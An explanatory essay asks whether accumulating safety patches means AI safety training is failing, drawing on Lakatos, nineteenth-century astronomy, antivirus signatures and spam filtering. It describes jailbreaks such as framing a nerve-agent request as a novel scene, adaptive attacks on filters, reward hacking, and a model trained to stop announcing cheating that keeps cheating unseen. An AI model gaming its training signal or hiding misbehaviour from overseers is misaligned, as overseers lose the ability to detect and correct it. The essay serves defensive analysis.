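# Does a Growing Pile of Fixes in AI Safety Training Mean the Approach Is Failing?

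## What a patch is, and what it means for a method to degenerate

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text. This first phase of training does not specifically teach a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a poisoning. Developers therefore add a second phase of training, along with filters and written rules, to keep the model from assisting with serious harm or acting against its users. These safeguards sometimes fail. For example, a user finds a wording that gets a forbidden answer, or a model working on someone's computer deletes files it should have left alone. A patch is a change that a developer makes in response to a specific observed failure, with the aim of preventing it from happening again.

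Suppose a developer has made forty patches in a year. One engineer looks at the list and sees good upkeep, because forty problems were found and fixed. A colleague looks at the same list, sees a method that was wrong from the start, and expects another failure report within the week. To tell who is right, they need to know what each patch did beyond stopping the failure that prompted it, and the list alone doesn't show that. Philosophers of science studied a very similar problem, how to repair theories that conflict with observation, long before chatbots existed.

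### How developers make a model refuse

Safety training follows a model's main learning phase and shapes what the model refuses, permits and aims at. Usually, people first write good answers, including refusals, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The developer then trains the model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model gives several answers to the same request, human raters say which they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The developer then adjusts the first model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the reward model scores its answers higher. In a common variant, an AI does much of the rating, using a written set of principles called a constitution.

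Dung and Mai explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training makes harmless answers more probable. This works only if the raters can recognise a good answer and the reward model represents their preferences accurately. If either assumption fails, a model can score well on the training signal without doing what its trainers meant to reward, which researchers call reward hacking.

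A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but comply when a user asks for a scene in a novel where an old chemist teaches an apprentice. To patch the safety training, the developer might write several hundred variants of the request, pair each with a refusal, add harmless requests for fiction with helpful answers so that the model does not start refusing novelists, and train again. This changes a great many weights slightly, so nobody can afterwards point to where the patch is in the model.

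A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads the user's request or the main model's draft answer and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. If the estimate is above some threshold, the system blocks the request or answer. The developer can patch the classifier by adding the chemist scene to its training examples or, more crudely, by lowering the threshold. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless questions from chemistry teachers. A harmless item that a defence blocks is called a false positive, and users notice these quickly.

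Rules are the easiest of these safeguards to inspect. They may be in the constitution that guides training, or in standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The patch is then a sentence, such as "do not give synthesis routes, even in fiction". Anyone can read, count and delete that sentence, which is not true of a patch to the weights.

Some jailbreaks matter much more than others. The chemist scene may work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Closing a universal jailbreak therefore does more than closing thirty unusual wordings, even though it counts as only one patch.

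### Why a count settles little

Patch complexity is the number of active patches together with their exceptions, interactions and upkeep. A rule against explaining how toxic gases form soon needs an exception for people asking what not to mix with bleach. Possible interactions grow faster than the number of patches. Forty patches make 780 pairs, and in any pair one patch may undo or distort the other. For example, a patch for excessive refusals can reopen a hole that an earlier patch had closed. Upkeep is needed because someone has to check that the old patches still work in each new version of the main model.

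All of this takes money and attention, but it is weak evidence that the method is wrong. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system begun in 1991, has received tens of thousands of bug fixes and runs most of the world's servers. Long use exposes flaws, and the maintainers of a healthy system fix them. A short list of fixes may mean that nobody has looked hard. The number of failures is hard to interpret without knowing how much use or testing it took to find them. Forty found by a dozen testers in an afternoon are more worrying than forty found by a hundred million users.

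The number of patches also doesn't show whether they overlap. Dung and Mai make this point about whole safety techniques in discussing defence in depth, the engineering practice of stacking several protections so that one can hold when another fails. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Dung and Mai note that if the techniques always fail in the same conditions, the probability stays at 0.1 and nine of the ten add no protection.

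Roughly the same arithmetic applies to patches. Suppose each of forty patches has a one-in-ten chance of also stopping some attack that nobody has reported yet. If these chances are independent, the attack gets past all forty with probability 0.9 to the fortieth power, or about 1.5 per cent. But if all forty respond to the same surface features, and so stop the same attacks, it gets through 90 per cent of the time, as it would against a single patch. Real collections of patches presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, and one cannot tell where by counting the patches.

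### Lakatos on the repair of theories

The most helpful distinction here comes from a long 1970 essay by Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, which forms the first chapter of his *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978). Lakatos argued that good scientists keep a theory even when an observation seems to refute it, and that they are right to do so. He was arguing against a simple reading of Karl Popper, on which a scientist says in advance what observation would refute a theory and abandons the theory when that observation comes. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, it could not properly account for the motion of the moon, but Newtonians kept it. When a planet departed from its calculated path, they re-examined their assumptions about the refraction of light in the atmosphere and hundreds of other conjectures, changed one of those, and left the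 laws of motion alone.

Lakatos called the protected laws the hard core of a research programme, and the adjustable assumptions around them its protective belt. Every programme needs such a belt because every programme grows "in a permanent ocean of anomalies", as he put it. Counting anomalies or repairs therefore cannot distinguish good programmes from bad ones.

The kind of repair can separate them. Lakatos considered a series of theories, T1, T2, T3 and so on, in which each theory adds an auxiliary hypothesis to the last to deal with an anomaly, and keeps whatever content of its predecessor has survived testing. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts a fact that nobody had expected, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions also come true. Lakatos called a series progressive if it meets both conditions, and degenerating otherwise. In a degenerating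 programme, theorists explain awkward facts only after they turn up.

In safety work, a fix is progressive if it also blocks failures that its makers did not use in building it, and its transfer is the extent to which it does so. A method is progressive while its fixes keep preventing failures nobody had yet reported, and degenerating when they only address failures already reported.

Lakatos's other conditions also apply to patches. Each theory in a series has to keep what its predecessor got right, so a patch that stops the chemist scene by making the model useless to novelists does not count as an advance. He also rejected rescues that reinterpret a term so that the theory claims less and the counterexample no longer applies. A developer who answered a jailbreak in Zulu by announcing that the safeguards had only ever covered English would be doing the same thing. Finally, he judged series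 of theories, and thought it was a category mistake to call one isolated theory scientific. Forty narrow patches in a row might therefore be a sign of degeneration, but a single one rushed out to stop something dangerous is not.

Lakatos also sorted the ways in which a rescue can be ad hoc, a word he used only as an insult.

- Some rescues predict nothing new. The safety counterpart is a filter that blocks the exact wording in the report.
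- Others do predict something new, and every such prediction fails. His example was a theory of radiation that Bohr, Kramers and Slater put forward in 1924. A developer repeats the pattern by retraining a classifier to catch harmful requests disguised as fiction, and then finding that it catches the old chemist and no other character.
- A rescue may even make new predictions that partly succeed and still belong to what Lakatos called a "patched up, arbitrary series of disconnected theories".

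The filter and the classifier in these examples are ad hoc fixes, since each blocks little beyond the failure that prompted it. The disconnected series is harder to recognise because each patch also stops a few similar failures, so the series passes a simple test of transfer. But nobody on the team can say what the forty failures have in common or where to look for the next. Lakatos thought much of the social psychology of his day was in this condition and called it, on the whole, worthless. That seems too harsh as a general rule, because quantum theory grew out of the radiation formula that Max Planck proposed in 1900, which is Lakatos's own example of a hypothesis with this fault.

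The essay also shows how a mistaken assumption behind a test can produce a reported failure. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that all atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Careful measurement put chlorine at 35.5, which seemed to refute him. But the measurement assumed that certain purifying procedures leave a pure element behind. That assumption was wrong, because ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. Reports of unsafe behaviour likewise depend on the standard a human or automated grader uses to mark answers as harmful, so some of the forty failures may be grading errors. A patch for one of those protects nobody and adds false positives.

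### Neptune and Vulcan

Two episodes in nineteenth-century astronomy show how little one can tell about a repair on the day somebody proposes it.

Uranus did not follow its calculated orbit. The encyclopedia entry *Lakatos, Imre (1922–1974)* recounts that Newtonians kept their basic theory and postulated another planet whose gravity was pulling Uranus off course. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris calculated where this planet had to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle used the Berlin Observatory's telescope to find Neptune within one degree of that position.

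Mercury's orbit also departed slightly from Newton's theory. Its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves forward about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than the theory predicts. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed much the same remedy, unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit, perhaps a planet. A country doctor with a telescope soon reported having seen it cross the face of the Sun, and astronomers named it Vulcan. They looked for it for decades, often during eclipses, and a few believed they had seen it, but no such planet exists. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravitation, accounts for the missing 43 seconds without adding anything.

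The same astronomer proposed both repairs, and each saved Newton's laws by positing a body that nobody had seen. Each made a testable prediction, since astronomers could search a definite region of the sky for the planet. So neither was ad hoc in the sense of predicting nothing. Lakatos observed that one can check at once, by logic alone, whether a new hypothesis predicts more than the old one did, but that finding out whether the extra predictions are true "may take an indefinite time". Confirming Neptune took weeks, while the Vulcan hypothesis survived for more than half a century, partly because Neptune's discovery had made hidden planets a respectable explanation.

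A developer shipping a patch is in Le Verrier's position. The developer can say on the day of release whether the patch is meant to do more than block the reported wording, but can only learn whether it does when people try attacks that weren't used to build it. A patch that generalised well last month is poor evidence that this month's will, no matter how similar the two look.

Lakatos invented a planetary story that comes closer to the worry about piles of patches. A planet strays from its predicted path, and a physicist posits a second planet to account for it. A telescope finds nothing, so the physicist posits a cloud of cosmic dust that hides the second planet. A satellite finds no dust, so the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Finding the planet, the dust or the field would have counted as a triumph for Newton's theory. When nothing is found, people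 forget the episode and keep the theory. This is the practical reason for Lakatos's demand that scientists keep the record public. If a developer writes down what each patch should prevent before releasing it, the record will show which patches failed. Otherwise, people remember the successes and come to treat the failures as "known issues".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos still thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory during the decades when they couldn't explain Mercury's orbit, even though Einstein turned out to be right and Newton wrong. Critics object that he never set a deadline for giving up a degenerating programme.

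### The epicycle story

People who complain about patches tend to mention epicycles. The familiar story about epicycles, if it were true, would be the best example on record of a method failing because its patches made it too complex. Ptolemy, working in Alexandria in the second century, described a system with the Earth at rest near the centre, in which each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose own centre moves around a larger one. In the story, medieval astronomers found errors and added circles to correct them, then circles on those circles, until the system was close to collapse and Copernicus replaced it with a simpler one. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the idea academic standing in 1962 when he wrote that "astronomy's complexity was increasing far more rapidly than its accuracy".

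For *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (Gingerich, 1975), the historian Owen Gingerich recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, the thirteenth-century tables that later astronomers used to work out where planets would appear. The tables rest on Ptolemy's original scheme, with a single epicycle each for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn and almost all of Ptolemy's own numbers. Gingerich then used them to generate daily positions for three centuries and compared the results with the almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac maker of the early 1500s. The match was so close that Stoeffler must have been using the plain Ptolemaic system as well. Gingerich concluded that the version with many added epicycles is "a latter-day myth".

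The numbers usually quoted with the story are also unreliable. One edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gave each planet forty to sixty epicycles. A more common claim is that Copernicus needed only thirty-four circles where Ptolemy had needed eighty. Robert Palter, another historian, named this the "80-34 syndrome" and traced it back as far as a popular history of 1898. Gingerich made a fairer comparison by counting only the circles that govern motion in longitude, and got fifteen for Ptolemy and eighteen for Copernicus. The new system was not noticeably more accurate at first, either. Predictions for Mars could be wrong by about five degrees before Copernicus and by nearly as much after. Gingerich was still arguing against the story four decades later, in a lecture for the American Institute of Physics, *The Greatest Myth in the History of Astronomy* (2017).

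Griffiths defends Kuhn in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?* (1988), accepting that the number of circles did not grow but pointing out that Kuhn never said it had. The complexity could have lain in the devices astronomers added to handle the slow drift of the equinoxes, or in the existence of a competing school that used no epicycles and, in one version, needed seventy-nine spheres. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that astronomy was in trouble, but it does not support the idea that the theory was failing because of its accumulated repairs. Griffiths also concedes that the history Kuhn cited does not show complexity increasing faster than accuracy.

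In fact, Ptolemy's system went some fourteen centuries with hardly any patches to its planetary models, and its errors went uncorrected. One reason is that astronomers before 1450 left almost no recorded observations, so they had little to base corrections on. A method can therefore need replacing even when it has few patches, if few people are checking it. Copernicus's own complaint was about how the parts fitted together. Ptolemy's scheme treated each planet separately and left the relative sizes of the orbits open, so Copernicus compared the whole to a body assembled from unrelated limbs, "monster rather than man". The Sun-centred system fixed the sizes of the orbits relative to one another.

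The myth still contains a sound mathematical idea. With enough circles upon circles, one can trace any smooth path as accurately as one likes. People came to appreciate this through Joseph Fourier's work in the nineteenth century, and Lakatos, in a paper with Elie Zahar, dated the myth from then. A scheme with that much freedom will fit every past observation but give no guidance about a path it has not yet fitted. Medieval astronomers did not use circles that way, but a list of forbidden phrases has exactly this freedom. Adding one more line can accommodate any reported jailbreak, so a perfect record against old attacks is no evidence about new ones.

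### Where the comparison with science breaks down

The largest difference between repairing a theory and repairing a safeguard is that people can respond to a safeguard by looking for ways around it, whereas Mercury's orbit didn't change in response to what Le Verrier published about it. This difference affects nearly everything we might borrow from Lakatos.

Someone who runs into a new filter tries other wordings, keeps the ones that get through and passes them on. Security researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker designs it for a particular defence rather than taking it from a fixed list. A test of transfer that relies on a fixed list can therefore overstate how well a patch works, even if the patch's makers never saw the listed attacks. The result also becomes outdated. When a comet returned on time, as Edmond Halley had predicted using Newton's theory, that was a permanent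 success for the theory. But a patch that stops dozens of unreported jailbreaks in March may, unchanged, stop none of the ones in circulation by June.

New failures are also harder to interpret when attackers adapt. In ordinary maintenance, we hope for depletion, meaning that new failures become less frequent as repairs remove existing flaws. With adaptive attackers, a steady stream of reports may mean that a great many flaws remain, that each patch leads attackers to look somewhere new, or only that more people are looking. To tell these apart, we need to measure both the attackers' effort and their successes over time.

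The system under repair can adapt too if the repair is training, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever it announces that it is about to cheat on a task. The model can avoid the penalty equally well by no longer cheating or by cheating without announcing it. A test that samples unreported failures in the usual places could miss the unannounced cheating entirely, because the patch has changed where failures are visible. Astronomers testing Newton's theory did not face this problem, because planets do not change their motion in response to being observed.

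A last difference is that a developer can use several safeguards at once, whereas a physicist who wants the true theory of gravitation has to choose between Newton's and Einstein's. Dung and Mai argue that a technique that fails in different cases from the others can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails whenever they do. A method that is only ever fixed after failures are reported may therefore be degenerating in Lakatos's sense and still be worth keeping, as one layer among several, for the old attacks it stops.

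## Antivirus signatures: a method that was demoted and kept

Antivirus software is one of the oldest safeguards maintained by fixing one discovered failure at a time. Since the late 1980s, its makers have collected malicious programs, or malware, written a short description of each, called a signature, and sent the signatures to customers' computers. In 2009 a single company wrote almost three million of them. The industry later reduced signatures to one layer of protection among several, so the case shows how much the number of signatures revealed while the method was becoming less effective.

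### From a captured sample to a signature

A signature is a pattern that identifies a known piece of malware. To make one, an antivirus company needs a sample, which may come from an infected customer, an email attachment or a decoy computer left exposed. Analysts or automated tools run the sample in isolation to confirm that it is harmful. They then choose a pattern that identifies it and test that pattern against a large collection of legitimate programs, because a signature that also matches part of Windows could disable customers' machines worldwide. The company sends out the signature in an update, and the scanner on each computer checks files against it.

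How far a signature transfers depends on the pattern it matches. The narrowest pattern is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, so a hash signature is a purely ad hoc fix. A string signature is broader. *Advances in Security in Computing and Communications* (2017) defines it as a string of characters present in the code of every member of a malware family, and credits Griffin, Schneider, Hu and Chiueh with a way to extract such strings automatically from a set of samples. One string can catch members of the family that nobody has captured yet, which makes it a modestly progressive fix.

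Malware authors responded by making the copies differ. *Malware Detection Module using Machine Learning Algorithms to Assist in Centralized Security* (2012) describes viruses that encrypt or modify parts of themselves so they no longer match the stored signatures. In the simplest version, each copy uses a new key to encrypt everything except the short decryption routine. A scanner can still look for that routine. Polymorphic malware varies the routine as well. Metamorphic malware rewrites its whole body, for instance by swapping instructions for equivalent ones.

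Criminals later moved the code that varied their malware onto their own web servers, where antivirus companies could not analyse it. Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2012) describes how this technique, server-side polymorphism, let attackers generate an almost unique version for each potential victim. A signature made from one victim's copy may not protect anyone else. According to Symantec's *Intelligence Report* (2011), about 72 per cent of emailed malware in September 2011 belonged to aggressive polymorphic strains.

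### What the counts measured

Symantec, the American company behind Norton AntiVirus, published a count of new signatures every year. Symantec (2009) gave 624,267 for 2007 and 1,656,227 for 2008, and the 2008 figure was more than 60 per cent of all the signatures it had ever recorded. The blogger amarbheenick (2009), in *Symantec Internet Security Threat Report Volume XIV*, reposted the company's highlights, where the change appears as a "265 percent increase". The rise was actually about 165 per cent, because the 2008 figure is 2.65 times the 2007 figure.

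A year later Symantec reported 2,895,802 new signatures for 2009, and it had also changed the earlier figures.

| Year | New signatures, as Symantec gave them in 2009 | As Symantec gave them in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 20,547 | 20,254 |
| 2003 | 18,827 | 19,159 |
| 2004 | 69,107 | 74,981 |
| 2005 | 113,025 | 113,081 |
| 2006 | 140,690 | 167,069 |
| 2007 | 624,267 | 708,742 |
| 2008 | 1,656,227 | 1,691,323 |
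| 2009 | – | 2,895,802 |

On the revised figures, the rise from 2007 to 2008 shrinks to 139 per cent. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011), a paper partly written at Symantec, gives another figure for 2008, nearly 1.8 million. The unit is also unclear, because Symantec's summary for 2008 labels the 1,656,227 as "threats", while the reposted highlights call them signatures.

The upward trend is still steep in every version of the count, but several things could have produced it. Criminals may have released more varied malware, Symantec may have automated the writing of signatures, or its engineers may have settled for narrower ones. If they had replaced a thousand hashes with one good string that matched the whole malware family, customers would have been safer and the count would have fallen. Nobody could expect new malware to run out, since criminals could make it as fast as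 the companies wrote signatures for it.

Dividing malware by signatures doesn't help much either. Help Net Security's *100 potential attacks per second blocked in 2009* reported that Symantec identified more than 240 million distinct new malicious programs in 2009, twice as many as in 2008. That makes about 83 new programs for each new signature, up from about 71 in 2008. The ratio doesn't measure coverage, because some of those programs matched older signatures and others presumably matched none. Its rise therefore doesn't show that signatures were getting broader.

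The headline figure changed the following year. Symantec (2011) listed 286 million "unique variants" of malware on its page of key numbers for 2010, which had no count of signatures. McAfee's *Mobile Device Attacks Surge* (2011) put the number of new pieces of malware that year at 20 million. Both companies were watching much the same internet, so the fourteenfold gap must come largely from what each chose to count. When a criminal's server makes a new file for every visitor, the number of distinct files mostly reflects the number of visitors.

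Signature counts probably stopped being informative in 2009. Symantec had begun to block files based on their reputation, and according to its report for that year, about 57 per cent of the threats it stopped this way were singletons, meaning files seen on only one computer. The company concluded that signature-based detection was "lagging behind the creation of malicious threats". After that, another million signatures could describe a million malware families or just files that would never appear again.

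### Cohen's proof and its limits

The American computer scientist Fred Cohen argued in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that complete defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems. He used "virus" in the strict sense of a program that spreads by inserting copies of itself, possibly altered, into other programs. *Cure of Computer Viruses* gives the core of his argument, a proof by contradiction, in a few lines of code.

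Suppose a procedure D can always correctly determine whether a program is a virus. Cohen constructs a program, CV, that runs D on itself and then does the opposite of what D predicts. If D classifies CV as a virus, CV infects nothing and so is not a virus. If D classifies CV as harmless, CV infects another program and so is a virus. D is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist. The reasoning closely resembles Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. David Chess and Steve White, two IBM researchers, later strengthened the result by showing that there can be a single virus that no program detects without error, even after analysts have a sample and understand it completely.

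The proof guarantees that every detector errs on at least one program, but it does not establish how many such programs exist, whether anyone has written one, or how much harm the error does. In Cohen's own example, a detector that labels CV a virus makes a harmless mistake, because CV then infects nothing and nobody needs it. An antivirus company can tolerate false positives on such strange programs, and even some misses, provided it stops most of the viruses its customers encounter. Comparable impossibility results for filters on language models likewise do not rule out filters that are useful despite some errors.

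The theorem also can't explain the decline of signatures. It was as true in 1990, when signatures worked well, as in 2010, when they were falling behind, and it applies equally to any replacement that tries to recognise viruses from their code. The difference by 2010 was that virus writers could make variants more easily.

### Reputation, behaviour and response

Antivirus companies first wrote generic signatures that covered whole families of malware and added heuristics, which are rules that look for suspicious features such as a malformed document. Attackers adapted to those as well. Symantec observed in its report for 2009 that attackers had begun to hide malicious code inside documents that opened as ordinary spreadsheets, because heuristics had become good at spotting malformed files.

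Reputation scoring was a larger change because it hardly depends on the file's contents. Symantec added it to its Norton products in September 2009. eWeek's *Symantec Norton 2010 Pushes Reputation Technology in Malware Battle* quotes an industry analyst who said in Symantec's own announcement that signature files and behavioural heuristics alone could no longer contain the threats.

Chau and colleagues describe Polonium, one part of the system. About 48 million computers, whose owners had volunteered, sent lists of their programs. The researchers used these lists to build a network that connected 903 million files to the computers that had them, with 37 billion links in all. Each file started with a probability of being good, which was 0.99 for files that experts had cleared and 0.01 for known malware. For unknown files, it rose with the number of computers that had them. Each computer also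 had a reputation score based on how its owner used it.

The algorithm then passed these estimates along the links. A file's estimate rose if it was on computers with good reputations and fell if it was on computers with bad ones. The algorithm used the updated file estimates to rescore the computers, then repeated the process. The researchers assumed that a good file is only slightly more likely than a bad one to be on a good computer (0.501 against 0.499), so it took many links to change an estimate much.

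To test Polonium, the researchers held back a tenth of the files that experts had labelled. Among files present on at least four computers, it caught 87 per cent of the malware and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the good files. Among files on two or three computers, it caught 48 per cent of the malware, which the researchers considered too low to be usable. Poor detection of rare files was a problem because about 850 million of the 903 million files had turned up on only one computer. Many of those were legitimate, since some programs change their own code during installation, so Symantec couldn't block every rare file.

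Even so, reputation systems left attackers with two flawed options. If they gave every victim a different file, they escaped the signatures, but each file was rare and had no good history. If they reused one file, it became common enough for someone to capture it and write a signature. One way around this was already in circulation. The Induc virus, the most widely observed new malware family of 2009, infected the tools that some programmers used to build their software, so companies unknowingly shipped it inside official installers. A system that favors known publishers and popular programs would rate such a file well.

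After Symantec deployed Polonium in August 2010, its analysts sampled files that customers were encountering and labelled them by hand. Polonium raised the detection rate of the company's existing methods by ten percentage points, again with 1 per cent false positives. Symantec was testing its own product, but the test measured the right thing, which was how much malware Polonium caught that the other methods had missed. *Guilt by Association* describes a successor called Aesop, which analysed which files tend to appear together on the same machines. Aesop identified 79 per cent of malicious files more than a week before the best existing techniques labelled them, with one false positive in ten thousand.

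Behaviour monitoring relies even less on the file's contents and watches what a program does once it runs. A program that encrypts hundreds of documents within a minute is suspect whatever its code looks like. Endpoint detection and response, which became the industry's main product in the following decade, extends this to a whole organisation. Software on each computer records which programs start, what they change and where they connect, and sends the record to a central store. Analysts can then trace an intrusion back to its start and cut off the affected machines. This approach assumes some attacks will get in. It also incorporated older methods, and *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) lists Polonium and Aesop among the forerunners of the reputation methods in these systems.

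### The dispute of 2014

In May 2014 Brian Dye, Symantec's senior vice president for information security, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus "is dead". ChannelWeb's *Symantec admits anti-virus is dead* reported his estimate that antivirus software caught 45 per cent of cyberattacks.

Dye's 45 per cent may have been antivirus's share of the attacks that Symantec blocked, although people have usually repeated it since to mean that the other 55 per cent of attacks succeed. In CIO's *Death of antivirus software greatly exaggerated*, Chandra Rangan, another Symantec vice president, said that the company's antivirus software stopped less than half of the threats it blocked. If Dye had the same figure in mind, his number does not measure how many attacks got through. This seems the likelier reading, because a company can count what it blocks much more easily than what it misses.

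Dye also had new services to sell. Symantec was setting up a team that week to help companies after a break-in, and it soon announced two premium services for businesses. Hackett (2014), in *No, anti-virus software isn’t dead (yet)*, reported that the company's quarterly revenue had fallen by 7 per cent and that it had just fired its second chief executive in two years. But antivirus still brought in more than 40 per cent of Symantec's revenue, so Dye also had reasons not to dismiss it. He soon told Hackett he had meant that antivirus alone is not enough.

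The security journalist Brian Krebs published a reply, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier endorsed in *Is Antivirus Dead?* (2014). Schneier agreed that antivirus fails against malware built specifically to evade it, but argued that it still stops the unsophisticated attacks that make up the internet's "background radiation". Dye and his critics therefore disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Signatures do badly against adaptive attacks and well against old malware that keeps circulating, so the percentage of attacks they catch depends on the mix of the two.

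Rival firms mostly took the position that suited their products. The head of Bromium, which sold an alternative, agreed that antivirus was dead and cited his company's survey, in which 85 per cent of 300 security professionals doubted that antivirus could stop targeted attacks. Managers at Kaspersky and Intel Security (formerly McAfee), both large antivirus makers, defended it. Brian Kenyon of Intel Security pointed out that antivirus also cleans up infected machines. Randy Abrams of the testing firm NSS Labs thought the argument was out of date, since products that used only signatures had been dead since the 1990s.

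An earlier report, "Anti-virus is dead", published by the analyst Robin Bloor in 2006, predicted that whitelisting, which allows only approved programs to run, would take over. Bloor was largely right about the weakness of signatures, but whitelisting never displaced antivirus on ordinary computers, because people keep installing new programs. It works well on shop tills and servers, where the list of approved programs seldom changes.

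Signatures have outlasted both predictions. In *AntiViruses under the Microscope*, Botacin, Domingues and colleagues (2022) examined commercial products hands-on, because most are closed-source and outsiders knew little about even basics such as the typical size of their databases. A year later, in *All You Always Wanted to Know About AntiViruses*, Botacin (2023) told a security conference that signatures "are still widely used", as are whitelists. Wide use is weak evidence of how much signatures contribute, since a company may keep them mainly because they use few resources. That efficiency is still useful, because a scanner can check a file against known patterns quickly and with few false positives, which leaves the slower methods with less to examine.

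Keeping the old layer takes maintenance and can also add security risks. In 2014 the researcher Joxean Koret argued that antivirus programs can make a computer easier to attack. They have to read many file formats, using code that tends to contain bugs and usually runs with the highest privileges on the machine.

### When an observer could have known

Symantec itself seems to have known this by 2007, when it began collecting the data behind its reputation system, before the largest yearly increases in the signature count. Ramzan (2008), one of the company's technical directors, predicted in a June lecture, *The Emerging Threat Landscape*, that more malware would appear that year than in all previous years combined. Ramzan also spoke of an "inflection point" between good and bad software. Once new malware outnumbers new legitimate programs, it starts to make sense to track the legitimate ones.

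The count rose more than fourfold between 2006 and 2007. That gave outsiders good reason to ask questions, but they could not have told from the count alone whether protection was getting worse. They could have told from public studies in 2007, which found that antivirus software had become much less effective, especially against new malware. One way to measure this is to freeze a product's signatures on a given day and test them on malware that appears later, which directly tests transfer. According to Hackett, most people in the field came to date the end of antivirus's primacy to around 2007.

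Signatures still helped Symantec block more than 245 million attempted attacks a month in 2008, according to Enterprise Strategies' *Web Increasingly Dangerous as Threats Grow at Record Pace, Symantec Report Reveals*. Symantec had roughly 2.6 million signatures by then, so the average was about ninety attempts a month per signature. An average like this can stay high for years because of a few signatures for widespread worms, even if most of the new ones never match a second file.

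## Spam filtering: from hand-written rules to learning and sender identity

Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, made up 44.99 per cent of the world's email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). Email remains usable because filters keep most of it out of people's inboxes. Early filters resembled antivirus signatures. Somebody saw a bad message and wrote a pattern to catch it next time. Mail providers later moved to filters that learn the patterns themselves, and then to checks on who is sending. Researchers and companies also targeted the banks that handled spammers' income.

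### Rules and respellings

Programmers wrote rules for early filters by reading spam and picking out common features, such as the greeting "Dear Friend" or a subject line in capitals with a row of exclamation marks. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter released in 2001, combined hundreds of these rules. Each matching rule added points to a message's score, or in a few cases subtracted them, and the filter marked the message as spam if the total reached a threshold, five by default.

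Rules worked well at first. The American programmer Paul Graham reported in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that searching for the single word "click" caught 79.7 per cent of the spam he had collected and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of his legitimate mail. He then spent about six months writing more rules, but the last few per cent of spam proved very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. He considered losing a legitimate email about ten times worse than receiving a spam email.

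Spammers also read their own mail and could see which words to avoid. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) gives "V1agra", "FREEE Offer" and "un$ubscribe" as typical respellings. If each of the six letters in "Viagra" has three forms that readers still recognise, the word has 729 spellings. An ad hoc rule blocks one of them. A cleverer rule can cover all 729 in one line, but spammers can evade it by putting full stops between the letters.

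### Graham's word probabilities

Graham proposed that the program find the telltale words itself, by comparing a user's spam with the same user's legitimate mail. His essay made the idea popular, though two research papers on it had appeared in 1998, as he acknowledged in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003).

He started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and counted how often each word appeared in each set. A word's spam probability was its rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and in legitimate mail. He doubled the legitimate counts to reduce false positives. For example, a word that appears 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate ones has a spam rate of 0.05 and a doubled legitimate rate of 0.005, so its probability is 0.05/0.055, or about 0.91. He kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and assigned 0.4 to words the filter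 had never seen.

For a new message, the filter took the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

It treated the message as spam if P was above 0.9. In Graham's example, "sex" has a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. The first product is 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603 and the second is 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, so P = 0.9603/0.9606, or 99.97 per cent. This is too high, because the formula treats the two words as independent evidence when they tend to occur together. Filters of this type are called naive Bayes filters because of that assumption. They often sort mail well anyway, since P only has to be on the correct side of the threshold.

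Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and produced no false positives. He tested it on his own mail after training it on his own mail, and he thought everyone should train their filter this way. Even if he tested all 4,000 or so of his legitimate messages, finding no false positives would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of about one in 1,300.

The larger advance was in how the filter handled respellings. Almost nobody writes "V1agra" in legitimate mail, so once a few copies have arrived, the respelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Respellings that had evaded the hand-written rule therefore made spam easier to catch, and nobody had to anticipate them or write new rules. The filter also picked up signs Graham had never considered, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text. To keep it up to date, a user only had to press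 a "delete as spam" button instead of the ordinary one.

Companies were slow to switch. In an undated *Plan for Spam FAQ*, Graham wrote that most commercial filters for mail servers still used rules.

### Padding spam with innocent words

The combination formula also shows how to attack the filter. Suppose a spammer adds two words, each with a spam probability of 0.01, to the message containing "sex" and "sexy". The first product becomes 0.9603 × 0.0001 and the second 0.0003 × 0.9801, so P falls from 99.97 per cent to about 25 per cent. Graham had already seen this happen by accident, when a spam got through because it mentioned Perl and Python, two programming languages that came up constantly in his real mail.

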